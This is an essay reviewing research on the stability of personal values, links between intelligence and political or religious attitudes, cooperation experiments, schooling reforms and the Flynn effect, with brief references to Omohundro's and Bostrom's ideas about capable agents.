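A single correlation for a whole sample does not distinguish between a person's most and least important values, although abandoning the most important one would matter much more. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) therefore asked whether people who consider a value very important hold on to it better than people who don't.

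Lake and colleagues surveyed 2,875 Australian adults in 2017 and again in 2019. Participants saw 21 sets of five values and picked the most and least important value in each set, so they couldn't rate everything highly. The researchers then calculated quantile correlations, which estimate how strongly the two years' scores are correlated around a chosen point in the distribution, such as the 80th percentile.

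| Value | Whole sample | 20th percentile | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over resources | .57 | .25 | .92 |
| Tradition | .66 | .37 | .90 |
| Achievement | .61 | .33 | .90 |
| Concern for nature | .67 | .41 | .90 |
| Caring for people close to one | .51 | .50 | .50 |
| Security of society | .47 | .45 | .50 |

Across all twenty values, the average correlation was .55 for the whole sample and .77 at the 80th percentile. The average for personality traits, by contrast, was about .75 both for the whole sample and for people who scored high on them.

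Lake and colleagues suggest that acting on a value strengthens it, and that people act more often on the values they care about most. For example, a man who cares deeply about tradition goes to ceremonies, and going confirms his view of himself as traditional. Random error is a less likely explanation, because it should be greatest for values in the middle, which people seldom pick as most or least important. Instead, stability mostly rose steadily from the least important values to the most important.

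The exceptions include both forms of benevolence (caring for the people one is close to and being someone they can depend on). Lake and colleagues think social pressure makes nearly everyone act on these values, whether or not they rank them high. Another possibility is that many scores crowded together near the top, because participants ranked benevolence and security highest overall. A small change in someone's answers could then move her past many others. Either way, one can't assume that kindness is especially stable in the people who value it most.

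The study lasted only two years, and its participants were 54 on average. Fewer than half of those who completed the first survey completed the last. Those who stayed cared more about security and dependability, and less about stimulation and power, than those who dropped out, so they may have been steadier people.

### Gifted teenagers, twenty years later

*A 20-Year Stability Analysis of the Study of Values* (1996), by Lubinski, Schmidt and Benbow, followed 203 American adolescents in the top 1 percent of intellectual ability. They took a later version of the test that Kelly had used, first at 13 and again at 33. Their raw ability was still growing at 13.

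Across the six themes, the correlation between people's scores at the two ages averaged .37, with a median of .34. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .37 means that about 62 of every 100 children in the top half for a theme at 13 would still be in the top half at 33, compared with 50 by chance. These correlations don't show whether the whole group moved, for example, towards religion or away from money.

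Lubinski and colleagues also correlated each person's six scores at 13 with their six scores at 33, which measures whether someone who cared more about knowledge than power still did twenty years later. The average of these 203 correlations was .30 and the median was .39. The average is below the median, so some people probably had correlations far lower than the rest, perhaps because their priorities had largely reversed. Any single person's figure is unreliable, though, because a correlation calculated from only six pairs of scores can be high or low by chance.

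A correlation within a profile can also be positive even if individuals' values aren't stable. If nearly all gifted children rate knowledge above religion, and nearly all gifted adults do too, then one person's profile at 13 will resemble a stranger's at 33. Researchers can check for this by pairing each person's profile at 13 with a stranger's at 33 and seeing how much lower the correlations are than when both profiles come from the same person.

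The participants' strongest theme at 13 matched or was adjacent to their strongest at 33 more often than chance would predict. The definition of "adjacent" makes this less impressive. Lubinski and colleagues worked out from the data which themes lay close together, and found that the theoretical, economic and political themes formed a cluster typical of males, while the aesthetic, social and religious themes formed one typical of females. A boy who put knowledge first at 13 and money first at 33 could therefore count as having stayed close to his original values, though many people would say he had changed them.

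### Forced choices

The Study of Values makes people choose between values, so its six scores always add up to the same total. Forced choice suits the question in one respect, because a person's values guide her conduct mainly through their ranking. The fixed total also affects the figures in several ways.

A girl who cares moderately about all six themes at 13 and much more about all of them at 33 would get the same scores both times. If another girl became devoutly religious but cared about everything else as much as before, her religious score would rise and, because the total is fixed, her other scores would fall by the same amount combined. For the same reason, if the group's average rose on some themes between 13 and 33, it must have fallen on others, even if the participants had not lost interest in anything.

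The six scores also depend on one another because their total is fixed. If they all vary equally between people, the average correlation between different themes at one sitting is −1/5, even if the underlying concerns are unrelated. The six stability figures are therefore not independent pieces of evidence. The German panels used ratings, which let people rate everything as important, so a correlation of .50 there is not quite equivalent to .50 on the Study of Values.

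### Comparing gifted and ordinary people

Kelly's couples are the closest comparison because they took an earlier version of the same test and retook it after twenty years. Their correlations averaged .49 before correction for the test's unreliability, compared with .37 for the gifted group. If the test was as reliable for the gifted teenagers as for Kelly's adults, at about .74, the corrected averages are roughly .50 for the teenagers and .67 for the couples.

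Age, rather than high intelligence, could explain why the gifted participants' values seem less stable. Kelly's participants were adults about to marry, while the gifted participants were 13 and had yet to go through most of adolescence, leave home or choose a career. Personality traits change faster in youth, and values may too. *Personality over time* uses data from *Stability and Change in Personality Traits and Major Life Goals* (Atherton, Grijalva and colleagues, 2021), which followed 251 people from college to midlife. After correction for measurement error, the average correlation between traits from one year to the next was about .91 during college and .98 afterwards. If ordinary people's values changed at the college rate from 13 to 22 and at the later rate from 22 to 33, the corrected correlation over the twenty years would be about .32, lower than the .50 estimated for the gifted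 group.

This rough calculation uses rates measured for traits. Its result is probably too low, because the same method predicts .42 for Atherton's participants between the start of college and age 40, and the actual figure was .55. But it shows that the gifted group's youth could account for the whole gap between them and Kelly's couples. The German panels can't settle this, because neither measured values at 13, and both used different questionnaires and much shorter intervals.

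Gifted teenagers' vocational interests seem to have lasted somewhat better than their values. Lubinski, Benbow and Ryan (1995), in *Stability of Vocational Interests Among the Intellectually Gifted From Adolescence to Adulthood*, tested 162 people in the top 1 percent of intellectual ability at age 13 and again fifteen years later. The median correlation between the two tests was .46 across people and .57 within each person's profile. The shorter interval and the different test may explain some of the difference from values, but it would not be surprising if interests were also more stable.

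The values of gifted 13-year-olds also help to predict what they do later. Achter, Lubinski and colleagues (1999) followed 432 of them who had taken both the Study of Values and the SAT, the American university entrance test, at 13. Each test improved on the other's predictions of whether they would take a degree in the humanities, in mathematics and science, or in something else by 23. Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005) found that the same combination of scores also predicted what kinds of jobs they had at 33. The children's answers must therefore have reflected something real, but a child's values may shape her career without lasting themselves. A girl who loves theory at 13 may become a physicist and still be one at 33, even though she now cares most about her salary.

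### Does intelligence make values more stable?

If Omohundro is right that capable agents protect their goals, we might expect very intelligent people to have unusually stable values. The study of gifted teenagers provides little support for this. But few of the teenagers can have tried to protect their ranking of the six themes, and a 13-year-old may not yet know which aims she would want to keep. Everyone in the study was also in the top 1 percent, so its correlations can't show whether stability rises or falls with intelligence across the population.

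To test this directly, researchers would give people of widely varying ability the same intelligence test and values questionnaire, then repeat the questionnaire years later. They would also need to estimate the questionnaire's reliability separately at different levels of ability. More intelligent people may understand the questions better and answer more consistently, which would make their values look more stable even if they weren't. A study of political attitudes would have the same problem, and well-informed people may also remember which position they are supposed to hold.

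Education is related to intelligence, but it also reflects family background and opportunity. In the German household survey, the values of graduates and non-graduates changed in broadly the same direction. Both groups came to care less about career success and money, but graduates did so later. Smallenbroek and colleagues suggest that this may be because a long education postpones the first job, marriage and children.

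## Whether more intelligent adults have different values

More intelligent adults differ from less intelligent adults of the same age in many attitudes and choices, usually by a modest amount. But nobody in these studies became more intelligent, and the differences between people predict what a gain in intelligence would do to one person only if intelligence caused them. Most of these studies also record opinions or choices, and two people who want the same things may still choose differently because one of them knows more or makes fewer mistakes.

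### Politics and religion

*Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (Deary, Batty and Gale, 2008) compared the intelligence of 7,070 Britons at age 10 with their social attitudes at 30. People who opposed racism also tended to approve of women having jobs, to be socially liberal and to trust the democratic system, so the researchers treated these attitudes as signs of one underlying trait. More intelligent children scored higher on this trait as adults, and the link was strong. Educational qualifications accounted for part of the link, but occupational class did not account for any of it.

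*Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes* found that, in two British samples with 15,874 members in total, less intelligent children grew into more racist adults, largely because they were more likely to hold conservative views. It probably shares its data with two other studies, so it should not be counted as independent confirmation of them. Its total is exactly the sum of the 7,070 people studied by Deary and colleagues and the 8,804 people born in 1958 whose attitudes Batty (2010) examined in *Social status, cognitive ability, and educational attainment*.

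Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, report small to moderate correlations. Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment*, cite one by Onraet and colleagues on right-wing attitudes and one by Jedinger and Burger on economic views. Dürlinger and Pietschnig (2022), in *Meta-analyzing intelligence and religiosity associations*, pooled 105 samples with 201,457 people. The last column below converts each correlation into a bet. If we drew 100 pairs of strangers, in how many would the more intelligent one score higher on the attitude? With no link the answer would be 50. (The conversion assumes that scores follow a bell curve.)

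| Attitude | Correlation with intelligence | Pairs in which the more intelligent person scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarianism | −.30 | 40 |
| Ethnocentrism | −.28 | 41 |
| Right-wing attitudes overall | −.20 | 44 |
| Religiosity | −.14 | 46 |
| Conservatism | −.13 | 46 |
| Fiscal conservatism | +.07 | 52 |

Political attitudes mix values with beliefs about facts. One questionnaire statement that Edwards and colleagues used is that obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues for children to learn. Agreeing with it comes close to ranking conformity high in Schwartz's sense. Another is that the country would have fewer problems if wealth were more equal, and an economist could reject that while caring about the poor as much as anyone. The authoritarianism items depend least on facts, and authoritarianism has the largest correlation with intelligence in the table,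 so intelligent people probably do differ somewhat in their values. But Onraet and colleagues suggest that stereotypes and conservative rules save mental effort. If so, less intelligent people may hold on to a rule partly because they find it harder to judge each case separately.

People also borrow opinions from their party. Edwards and colleagues note that support for price controls among Republican activists rose from 37 to 82 percent after President Nixon introduced them. The activists' values can hardly have changed that fast. Edwards and colleagues also found that more intelligent people in their own Minnesota sample were less fiscally conservative, the reverse of the small correlation in the table. They speculate that intelligent people who moved left over social issues then adopted the economic views of their new allies.

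More intelligent adults tend to be slightly less religious. Dürlinger and Pietschnig tried 192 reasonable ways of selecting and analysing the studies, and all 135 that gave a statistically significant result showed this negative link. In a later paper, *The negative intelligence-religiosity link may be differentiated according to cognitive test g-loadings* (2026), they list three explanations that other researchers have proposed. More intelligent people may think more analytically and so doubt more. They may conform less to the beliefs around them, in which case the link should weaken or reverse in a society of atheists. Or believers and unbelievers may share a need for a sense of control, which some people get from their intelligence and others from religion.

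Religious practice is even less closely related to intelligence than belief is. Dürlinger and Pietschnig compared attendance at services with scores on ten tests of ability and knowledge among 12,686 young Americans first interviewed in 1979. The correlation with arithmetic reasoning was −.01. The strongest correlation, −.15, was with knowledge of cars and workshops. Men did much better on that test and went to services less often, which probably explains some of that correlation.

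### Risk, patience and crime

Someone who chooses £20 for certain over a coin toss that could win them £100 may dislike risk, or may not have worked out that the toss is worth £50 on average. A review by Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2018), *On the Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Risk Preference*, found that more intelligent people tend to take more risks when the odds are good and to avoid risks that are likely to harm them. This favours the second explanation, because a taste for danger would lead them to take both kinds of risk. The link between intelligence and risk-taking may be modest, since a meta-analysis, *Cognitive ability and risk aversion*, concluded that it depends on the kind of risk and is weaker than some earlier studies suggested.

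More intelligent people also tend to be more patient, in that they will wait longer for a larger reward. They may care more about their future selves. They may also find it easier to picture next year or calculate interest, or they may trust that the money will arrive because they have usually had enough of it. This kind of patience is a poor guide to values unless researchers can rule out these other explanations.

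On average, people with criminal convictions score lower on IQ tests than other people. This may be because intelligent people care more about others, but they also have better-paid alternatives to stealing, foresee punishment more clearly and may get caught less often. Psychopathy reflects values more directly than convictions do, because clinicians diagnose it partly from a lack of remorse and concern for others. Psychologists have generally found only a weak link between psychopathy and IQ. Some psychopaths are very intelligent, which is consistent with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

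### Cooperation that pays

Cooperation looks more like a moral quality than patience does, so it is a good case for separating values from skill. *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) reports experiments with student volunteers in which intelligence had a large effect on long-run cooperation. The main game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A player's points in each round were as follows.

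| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 48 | 12 |
| Player defects | 50 | 25 |

Defecting always earns more in the current round, but after each round there was a 75 percent chance that the same two people would play another, so a pair could expect about four rounds. Suppose the partner cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for good. A player who always cooperates can expect 48/(1 − .75) = 192 points. One who defects from the start gets 50 points and then 25 in each later round, for an expected total of 50 + (.75 × 25)/(1 − .75) = 125. An entirely selfish player should therefore cooperate with such a partner.

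Proto and colleagues sorted volunteers by their scores on a reasoning test, without telling them, so that high scorers played only with high scorers and low scorers with low scorers. Both groups cooperated about equally often at first. During the session, cooperation rose to between 80 and 90 percent among the high scorers but stayed at about 40 percent among the low scorers.

If the high scorers had valued cooperation more, we would expect a difference in the first few games, before anyone had learned how the others played. When asked afterwards why they cooperated, the two groups were also about equally likely to say that it felt right or made them feel nice. These answers are weak evidence by themselves, since people don't always know their motives, but they matched how the volunteers played. Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, did raise cooperation in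 the first round, but the effect then faded.

When the researchers shortened the game by cutting the chance of another round to 50 percent, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session. The shorter game gave players less reason to cooperate. Suppose every partner either always defects or cooperates until somebody defects. In the longer game, opening with cooperation loses 13 points against the first kind of partner and gains 67 against the second, so it earns more on average if at least 16 percent of partners are of the second kind. In the shorter game the gain is only 21 points, and the required share rises to 38 percent. The high scorers seem to have cooperated when it was likely to earn them more points.

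The low scorers' trouble was mostly with carrying out a plan. They were more likely to defect immediately after a round in which both players had cooperated, which earned them two extra points and ruined the rest of the game. Proto and colleagues compare this to goal neglect, in which a person can state a rule when asked but fails to apply it. In games that offered no such temptation, the two groups did about equally well once they had agreed on what to do. The researchers describe mistakes with the formula

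$$P(\text{mistake}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\lambda d}}$$

where $d$ is how much better the best choice is by the player's own standards, and $\lambda$ is how accurately she chooses. If $d$ is 2, a player with a $\lambda$ of 0.5 makes a mistake 27 percent of the time, and one with a $\lambda$ of 1.5 does so 5 percent of the time. They want exactly the same thing. Somebody who saw only their conduct might conclude that one was loyal and the other treacherous.

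Cooperation also depended on who played together. Low scorers who played only with each other cooperated about 14 percent less than people in mixed groups. In the mixed groups, cooperation rose over time among both more and less intelligent players, perhaps because the better players taught the others by punishing defection. The less intelligent players cooperated more there without becoming more intelligent or, as far as anyone knows, acquiring new values.

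In a follow-up by Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell when players learned about each other's intelligence. More intelligent players trusted their partners less when those partners were less able. In a different game, where players had to settle on one of two outcomes and each preferred a different one, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that more intelligent people have more goodwill in general.

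Burks and colleagues found better evidence of a difference in values in a trust game, which Proto and colleagues describe. The first player could give money to the second, who could then return some, and the game was played only once. More intelligent people gave more as first players. As second players, they returned more to partners who had been generous and less to those who hadn't. A selfish second player had no reason to return anything, because there were no later rounds. More intelligent people may therefore care more about repaying others in kind, unless they were applying a habit from ordinary life, where people meet again.

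### Brothers, sisters and adopted children

Intelligent people more often grow up with educated parents, who tend to have distinctive views on politics and religion. Comparing siblings removes the influences they share. If the brother with the higher IQ also tends to be more liberal, their shared upbringing can't explain the difference. Edwards and colleagues cite a study of about 700 Swedish siblings in which the links between IQ and political values were about as strong within families as in the whole sample.

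Edwards and colleagues studied over 300 American families, many with adopted children. The children took IQ tests at about age 15 and answered questions about politics at about 32. The researchers combined four political scales into one score, with higher numbers meaning further left. The table gives the effect of a one standard deviation (15-point) increase in IQ on that score, in standard deviations of the score, with a 95 percent range calculated from the published standard errors.

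| Comparison | Effect | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All participants, parents included | .35 | .28 to .42 |
| Siblings | .26 | .05 to .47 |
| Siblings, controlling for education and income | .23 | .01 to .44 |
| Genetic estimate | .59 | .31 to .86 |
| Genetic estimate, controlling for parents' genes | .54 | .18 to .91 |
| The same, controlling for education and income as well | .38 | −.10 to .86 |

The sibling estimate is about three-quarters of the estimate for everyone, so family background may explain some of the link between IQ and politics, but probably not most of it. The range is wide, though, and something only one sibling experienced, such as having an inspiring teacher, could have affected both that sibling's IQ and politics.

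The genetic estimates address that problem. They rely on polygenic scores, which combine millions of genetic variants into a single prediction (Lin 2026, *What do polygenic scores really predict?*). These scores explain up to 18 percent of the differences between people in mental ability and education. But parents who pass on the variants also provide the home. Cheesman, Hunjan and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Adopted and Nonadopted Individuals Reveals Gene–Environment Interplay for Education*, found that the scores predicted years of education twice as well in people who grew up with their biological parents as in adoptees. *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction*, which did not rely on adoptees, similarly found that predictions of IQ and school achievement were on average 60 percent weaker within families than between them.

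Edwards and colleagues therefore took the parents' scores into account. Each child inherits a random half of each parent's genes, so among children whose parents have the same average score, chance decides who gets the higher one. They also included adoptees born in South Korea, whom agencies seem to have placed with families more or less at random. To estimate the effect of IQ on politics, they divided the polygenic score's effect on politics by its effect on IQ. If an increase of one standard deviation in the score raises IQ by 0.3 standard deviations and moves politics by 0.15 standard deviations, then an increase of one standard deviation in IQ moves politics by 0.15/0.3, or 0.5 standard deviations. This works only if the genes affect politics solely through intelligence.

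These genes may well have other effects. They might also make people more open to new experience, and that openness might move them to the left. Intelligent people may also tend to marry liberals, in which case their children would inherit both sets of genes, and a score built to predict intelligence would partly predict politics directly. Even if neither happened, .54 is probably too high. Edwards and colleagues calculate that if the true effect were .30, a study of this size would have only a 40 percent chance of detecting it after controlling for parents' genes. When a small study does detect an effect, it is often because chance exaggerated it.

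The sibling and genetic results together make it fairly likely that intelligence has some causal effect on political attitudes, particularly authoritarianism (the sibling estimate was −.35), but they don't show how. Edwards and colleagues mention that intelligent people might know more, have different interests to protect, or be better at spotting which opinions are prestigious. Only the first explanation would support the rationalist view that better reasoning leads people towards moral truth, and knowing more might change people's factual beliefs without changing their values.

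### Reasoning for one's own side

Rationalism also predicts that good reasoners will come to agree with each other. The most intelligent people are less authoritarian on average, but they differ from each other nearly as much as everyone else does. With a correlation of −.30 between intelligence and authoritarianism, the standard deviation of authoritarianism among people with identical IQs is about 95 percent of the whole population's ($\sqrt{1 - .30^2} \approx .95$), assuming the relationship is the same at every level of IQ.

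Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic argued in 2017 that skill with numbers can even widen political disagreement. They gave Americans a problem about gun control in which the obvious answer was wrong. In a problem of this sort, crime might fall in 200 of 300 cities that banned handguns and in 80 of 100 cities that did not. Comparing 200 with 80 suggests that the ban worked, but comparing the proportions, 67 percent and 80 percent, suggests the opposite. Numerate people were more likely to use their skill when the obvious answer went against their politics, which the researchers called motivated numeracy. The partisan gap was therefore widest among the people best able to read the data.

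A larger study whose methods the researchers had fixed in advance, *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), did not reproduce the finding. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) tested 746 Western Europeans with data about immigration. Participants used their numerical skill selectively, but the most numerate were no more polarised than the rest. So there isn't good evidence that numeracy in general makes people more partisan, though the failed replication doesn't show that it makes them less partisan either. If the original finding were solid, it would suggest that people use intelligence to protect what they already believe. That would fit the Humean view that reason serves existing desires, and would resemble Omohundro's prediction that capable agents defend their goals.

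### What the correlations imply for a large gain

It is tempting to use these correlations to predict the values of people far more intelligent than anyone alive. Suppose that a value correlates with IQ at $r$, that the whole correlation is due to intelligence affecting the value, and that the effect is linear, so that each extra IQ point has the same effect as the last. A gain of $k$ standard deviations in IQ then moves the value by $k \times r$ standard deviations. If everyone gains the same amount and the value follows a bell curve, the old and new distributions overlap by

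$$2\,\Phi\left(-\frac{k|r|}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The table gives the results for a gain of 45 IQ points and for one of 105 points, or seven standard deviations, which some advocates of human intelligence amplification have in mind.

| Correlation | Shift after 45 points | Overlap | Shift after 105 points | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
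| .10 | 0.3 | 88% | 0.7 | 73% |
| .20 | 0.6 | 76% | 1.4 | 48% |
| .30 | 0.9 | 65% | 2.1 | 29% |

Even if a correlation between intelligence and a value is too weak to tell us much about an individual, it could transform a society's values if intelligence rose enough. If the correlation were .10 and intelligence rose by 45 points (three standard deviations), the average person would end up where someone at the 62nd percentile used to be, and few people would notice. If the correlation were .20 and intelligence rose by seven standard deviations, the average person would end up at the old 92nd percentile.

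Correcting for random error in the tests would make these shifts larger. If the intelligence test and the values questionnaire each had a reliability of .70, an observed correlation of .20 would correspond to a true correlation of .29. A gain of seven standard deviations in intelligence would then move the value by 2.0 standard deviations instead of 1.4.

There is hardly any evidence that the relationship stays linear at such high IQs. If IQ followed a bell curve exactly, fewer than one person in 700 billion would be seven standard deviations above the mean, and far fewer than 700 billion people have ever lived. Even at an IQ of 145 or above, a sample of 7,070 would include only about ten people. The correlations come almost entirely from people with IQs between 70 and 130. If less intelligent people rely on rigid rules because thinking through each case is too much work, the effect should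 level off once a person can do that work easily. It could also become steeper if a far more intelligent person thought of considerations that have never occurred to anyone.

The correlation may not all be causal, and estimates of the causal part are imprecise. Multiplying the range for siblings in Minnesota by seven gives a shift in politics of between 0.3 and 3.3 standard deviations, which would leave an overlap of between nearly 90 percent and about 10 percent. The effect also seems to depend on the society. Edwards and colleagues report that over 90 percent of the variation between results in the meta-analyses of political attitudes comes from real differences between the studies rather than chance. The siblings had grown up with their advantage, whereas an adult who became more intelligent at forty would already have a career, friends and settled opinions. Some of the advantage's effect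 may also have come from being cleverer than the people around them, and that part would disappear if everyone gained equally.

As intelligence rises, people's behavior could change direction even if their values stayed the same. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player does best to cooperate with a partner who punishes defection, and can expect 192 points. But a player clever enough to defect without the partner noticing could expect 50 points in every round, or 200 in total. So although cooperation rose with intelligence over the range that Proto and colleagues studied, a selfish player who was intelligent enough would go back to cheating.

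## Schooling, rising test scores and moral change over generations

Governments have made millions of children stay in school longer than they would have chosen, and average test scores rose through most of the twentieth century. In both cases, ability rose for reasons that had little to do with what people cared about. These changes therefore help show what happens when ability rises, which comparing adults who have always differed in intelligence cannot do.

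### What an extra year of school does to IQ

Intelligent children tend to stay in school longer, so the correlation between schooling and IQ doesn't prove that school makes anyone more intelligent. In *How much does education improve intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) pooled 42 datasets covering 615,812 people from three kinds of study that try to account for this.

| Design | Who is compared | IQ points per extra year | Main weakness |
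|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier IQ | People with similar early scores but different amounts of schooling | 1.2 | Whatever made some of them stay on may also have raised their later scores |
| School-leaving laws | People whom a new law did or did not keep in school | 2.1 | Covers only pupils who would otherwise have left early |
| Entry cutoff | Children of nearly the same age in different school years | 5.2 | Nobody has checked whether the gain lasts into adulthood |

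The overall average was 3.4 points, but the three designs measure different things at different ages. The estimate from school-leaving laws is the most useful here because the best research on schooling and values relies on the same kind of law. Norway, for example, raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, some areas earlier than others. This allowed Brinch and Galloway to compare young men from areas with and without the new rule. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports a gain of 3.7 points per year of school, based on army tests of more than 100,000 of these men at 19.

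The gain was no smaller at 71 than at 18 in the studies of school-leaving laws, but in the studies that controlled for earlier IQ, it shrank from about 2.2 points at 18 to 0.5 at 83. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* argues that the latter studies overstate the benefit of higher education because they ignore errors in the early test. For example, a bright girl who has a bad day when tested at 11 gets a score below her ability. She is then more likely than others with that score to go to university and to do well on a later test, even if university teaches her nothing.

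Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not tell whether school raises general intelligence or only separate skills, because nearly all the studies reported single tests. In the entry-cutoff studies, a year of school added 6.2 points on tests of taught subjects such as reading and arithmetic, and 3.8 points on other tests. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, found gains in working memory, knowledge and fluid reasoning among 6,567 children aged 9 to 11. So school improves more than the subjects it teaches, though it may not raise general intelligence.

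### What it does to values

*The Effect of Education on Religion* (Hungerman, 2013) uses census answers from 755,386 Canadians. In 1961 Quebec raised its school-leaving age from 14 to 15. Pupils who turned 14 that year got about 0.2 years more schooling than those who had just missed the change, and the share who later reported having no religion was about 1 percentage point higher. If the law affected religion only through schooling, a full extra year would raise that share by about 5 points (1/0.2). Hungerman's estimates for all the provinces together were 4.4 and 5.7 points, which are large increases in a sample where only 8.5 percent had no religion.

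In a simple comparison of the same Canadians, the result is the opposite, and those with more schooling were more likely to belong to a religion. Hungerman suggests that some people have a taste for civic life that leads them both to stay in school and to join a church. This reversal is a good reason to distrust correlations found by comparing adults, including those between intelligence and attitudes.

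Belonging to a religion also differs from believing in it or practising it. Gulesci and Meyersson found that Turkey's 1997 extension of compulsory schooling made ever-married women less likely to study the Qur'an, but had no significant effect on whether they prayed five times a day or fasted during Ramadan. Their sample was small, so they could have missed a modest effect.

Schooling also seems to make people more favourable to immigrants. Cavaille and Marshall (2018), in *Education and Anti-Immigration Attitudes*, studied six reforms that kept people in school longer in Denmark, France, Great Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden. The people affected were less likely as adults to oppose immigration or to feel close to far-right parties. d'Hombres and Nunziata (2016), in *Wish you were here?*, reached a similar conclusion from European reforms, some of them probably the same. They also found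 that education led people into occupations where immigration harmed them less. People who no longer compete with immigrants for work may stop objecting to them without caring about them any more than before.

Studies using similar methods have found similar results on other international questions. *The Effect of Education on Support for International Trade* reports that education reforms in eighteen countries increased support for free trade, and Haftel and Solodoch found greater support for the United Nations after reforms in twenty-one countries.

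### Why schooling doesn't isolate intelligence

An extra year of school could change a pupil's values for reasons unrelated to her intelligence. Haftel and Solodoch considered whether schooling raises support for the UN by serving people's economic interests, by informing them, or by teaching them cosmopolitan values. Their data on curricula and textbooks mainly supported the last explanation. Not every school teaches those values. German schools in the 1930s taught contempt for Jews as well as arithmetic, and an extra year there could easily have raised a boy's IQ and made him more antisemitic.

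Most of the effect Hungerman found probably comes from something about school other than the rise in IQ. A leaving law raises IQ by about 2.1 points, or 0.14 standard deviations, per year of school. In Dürlinger and Pietschnig's meta-analysis, intelligence had a correlation of −.14 with religiosity. If that correlation were entirely causal, the extra year would lower religiosity by 0.14 × 0.14, or about 0.02 standard deviations. If religiosity follows a bell curve, the share of Canadians without a religion would then rise from 8.5 percent to about 8.8 percent, whereas Hungerman's estimates imply at least 12.9 percent. Even if the correlation were three times as large, the predicted share would be only about 9.4 percent.

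### The Flynn effect

Companies that sell IQ tests periodically rescale them to keep the average at 100. In the early 1980s the philosopher James Flynn noticed that each generation did better than the last on the same questions, a trend the rescaling had hidden. In an interview for Scientific American's *The Flynn Effect* (2012), he put the gain at about three points per decade in the United States, Britain and Germany. Dutch army recruits outscored their fathers by 20 points on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning about abstract patterns. At three points per decade, an average person from 1910 would score about 70 today.

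Flynn thought his great-grandparents' generation had different habits of mind, not that they were mentally disabled. In the 1920s the psychologist Alexander Luria told Russian village headmen that bears are white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow at the North Pole. When he asked what colour bears at the North Pole were, they replied that they had never been there and had only seen brown bears. They managed their own affairs well, but would not draw a conclusion from a premise that nobody they trusted had witnessed.

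The gains are too uneven to look like a rise in general intelligence, which should improve scores on every kind of mental test. They have been large on tests that require people to classify things or work with abstractions, but Americans gained only about three points in arithmetical reasoning between 1950 and the early 2000s. Over roughly the same period, adults gained more than 17 points in active vocabulary, while children gained only four. Flynn preferred to call people's brains today "more modern" rather than more intelligent. People did get better at classifying and working with abstractions, though. These are important skills, and moral arguments often depend on them because following such arguments involves imagining being somebody else.

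In some countries, scores have since fallen. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, examined the army test scores of Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991. The average rose at first, then declined among men born after 1975. Bratsberg and Rogeberg found the same rise and fall between brothers, so the causes must be mostly environmental, although they could not say which ones. Some had proposed that scores fell because less intelligent parents were having more children, but that would change the mix of families, and could not make younger brothers score lower than older brothers with the same parents.

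*What Causes the Anti-Flynn Effect?* (Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues, 2018) collects reports of declining test scores from 13 countries. But the economics blog Conversable Economist (2019) notes that large losses in formal reasoning may come with gains in more concrete reasoning.

### The argument that better reasoning widened moral concern

Flynn thought that the new habits of mind had improved moral argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker built a larger theory on this in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which Big Think's *Blogging Better Angels* summarises. The argument has roughly these steps:

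1. During the twentieth century, people became much better at reasoning about abstract and hypothetical cases.
2. Everybody wants others to treat them decently, and has to live among people who can hurt them. They therefore need to argue that it is wrong for others to hurt them.
3. Someone who reasons well can see that the same argument applies when the roles are reversed, and that it applies to strangers as much as to neighbours.
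4. People who see this will, at least often, change how they treat others.
5. The rise in abstract reasoning therefore helped to reduce violence and prejudice.

Pinker compares moral reasoning to an escalator, because a person who takes the first step may end up much further along than she intended. The argument is less opposed to Hume than it looks, because people start from their existing desire for their own safety and work out by reasoning what else they are committed to.

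The second step works best between equals. A plantation owner did not have to persuade the people he enslaved, because he could use overseers and the law to force them. He could also say "I don't want you to hurt me" without committing himself to anything about how other people should be treated.

A more serious problem with the fourth step is that people can reason better and still be racist, as one of Flynn's own stories illustrates. He and his brother asked their mildly prejudiced father how he would feel if he woke up black, and he told them it was the dumbest thing they had ever said. Flynn adds that a modern racist would see the point of the question and reply that turning black would change him as a person. Kohlberg's interviews had the same problem.

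Pinker also cites evidence that intelligent people cooperate more in the prisoner's dilemma. But in the experiments by Proto and colleagues, the intelligent players seem to have cooperated mainly because it earned them more points.

### Does the timing fit?

Some of the most important moral changes came too early for rising test scores to explain them. Britain banned the slave trade in 1807 and passed a law abolishing slavery in most of its empire in 1833. Nobody gave IQ tests then, but scores can't have been rising for long before 1910. If they had risen by three points per decade since 1800, the average person in 1800 would have had an IQ of about 37 by today's standards and could hardly have run a farm. In the figures Pinker uses, most of the fall in European homicide also came before 1900. The rate was about 40 per 100,000 people a year in the fourteenth century and 1.3 at the end of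 the twentieth.

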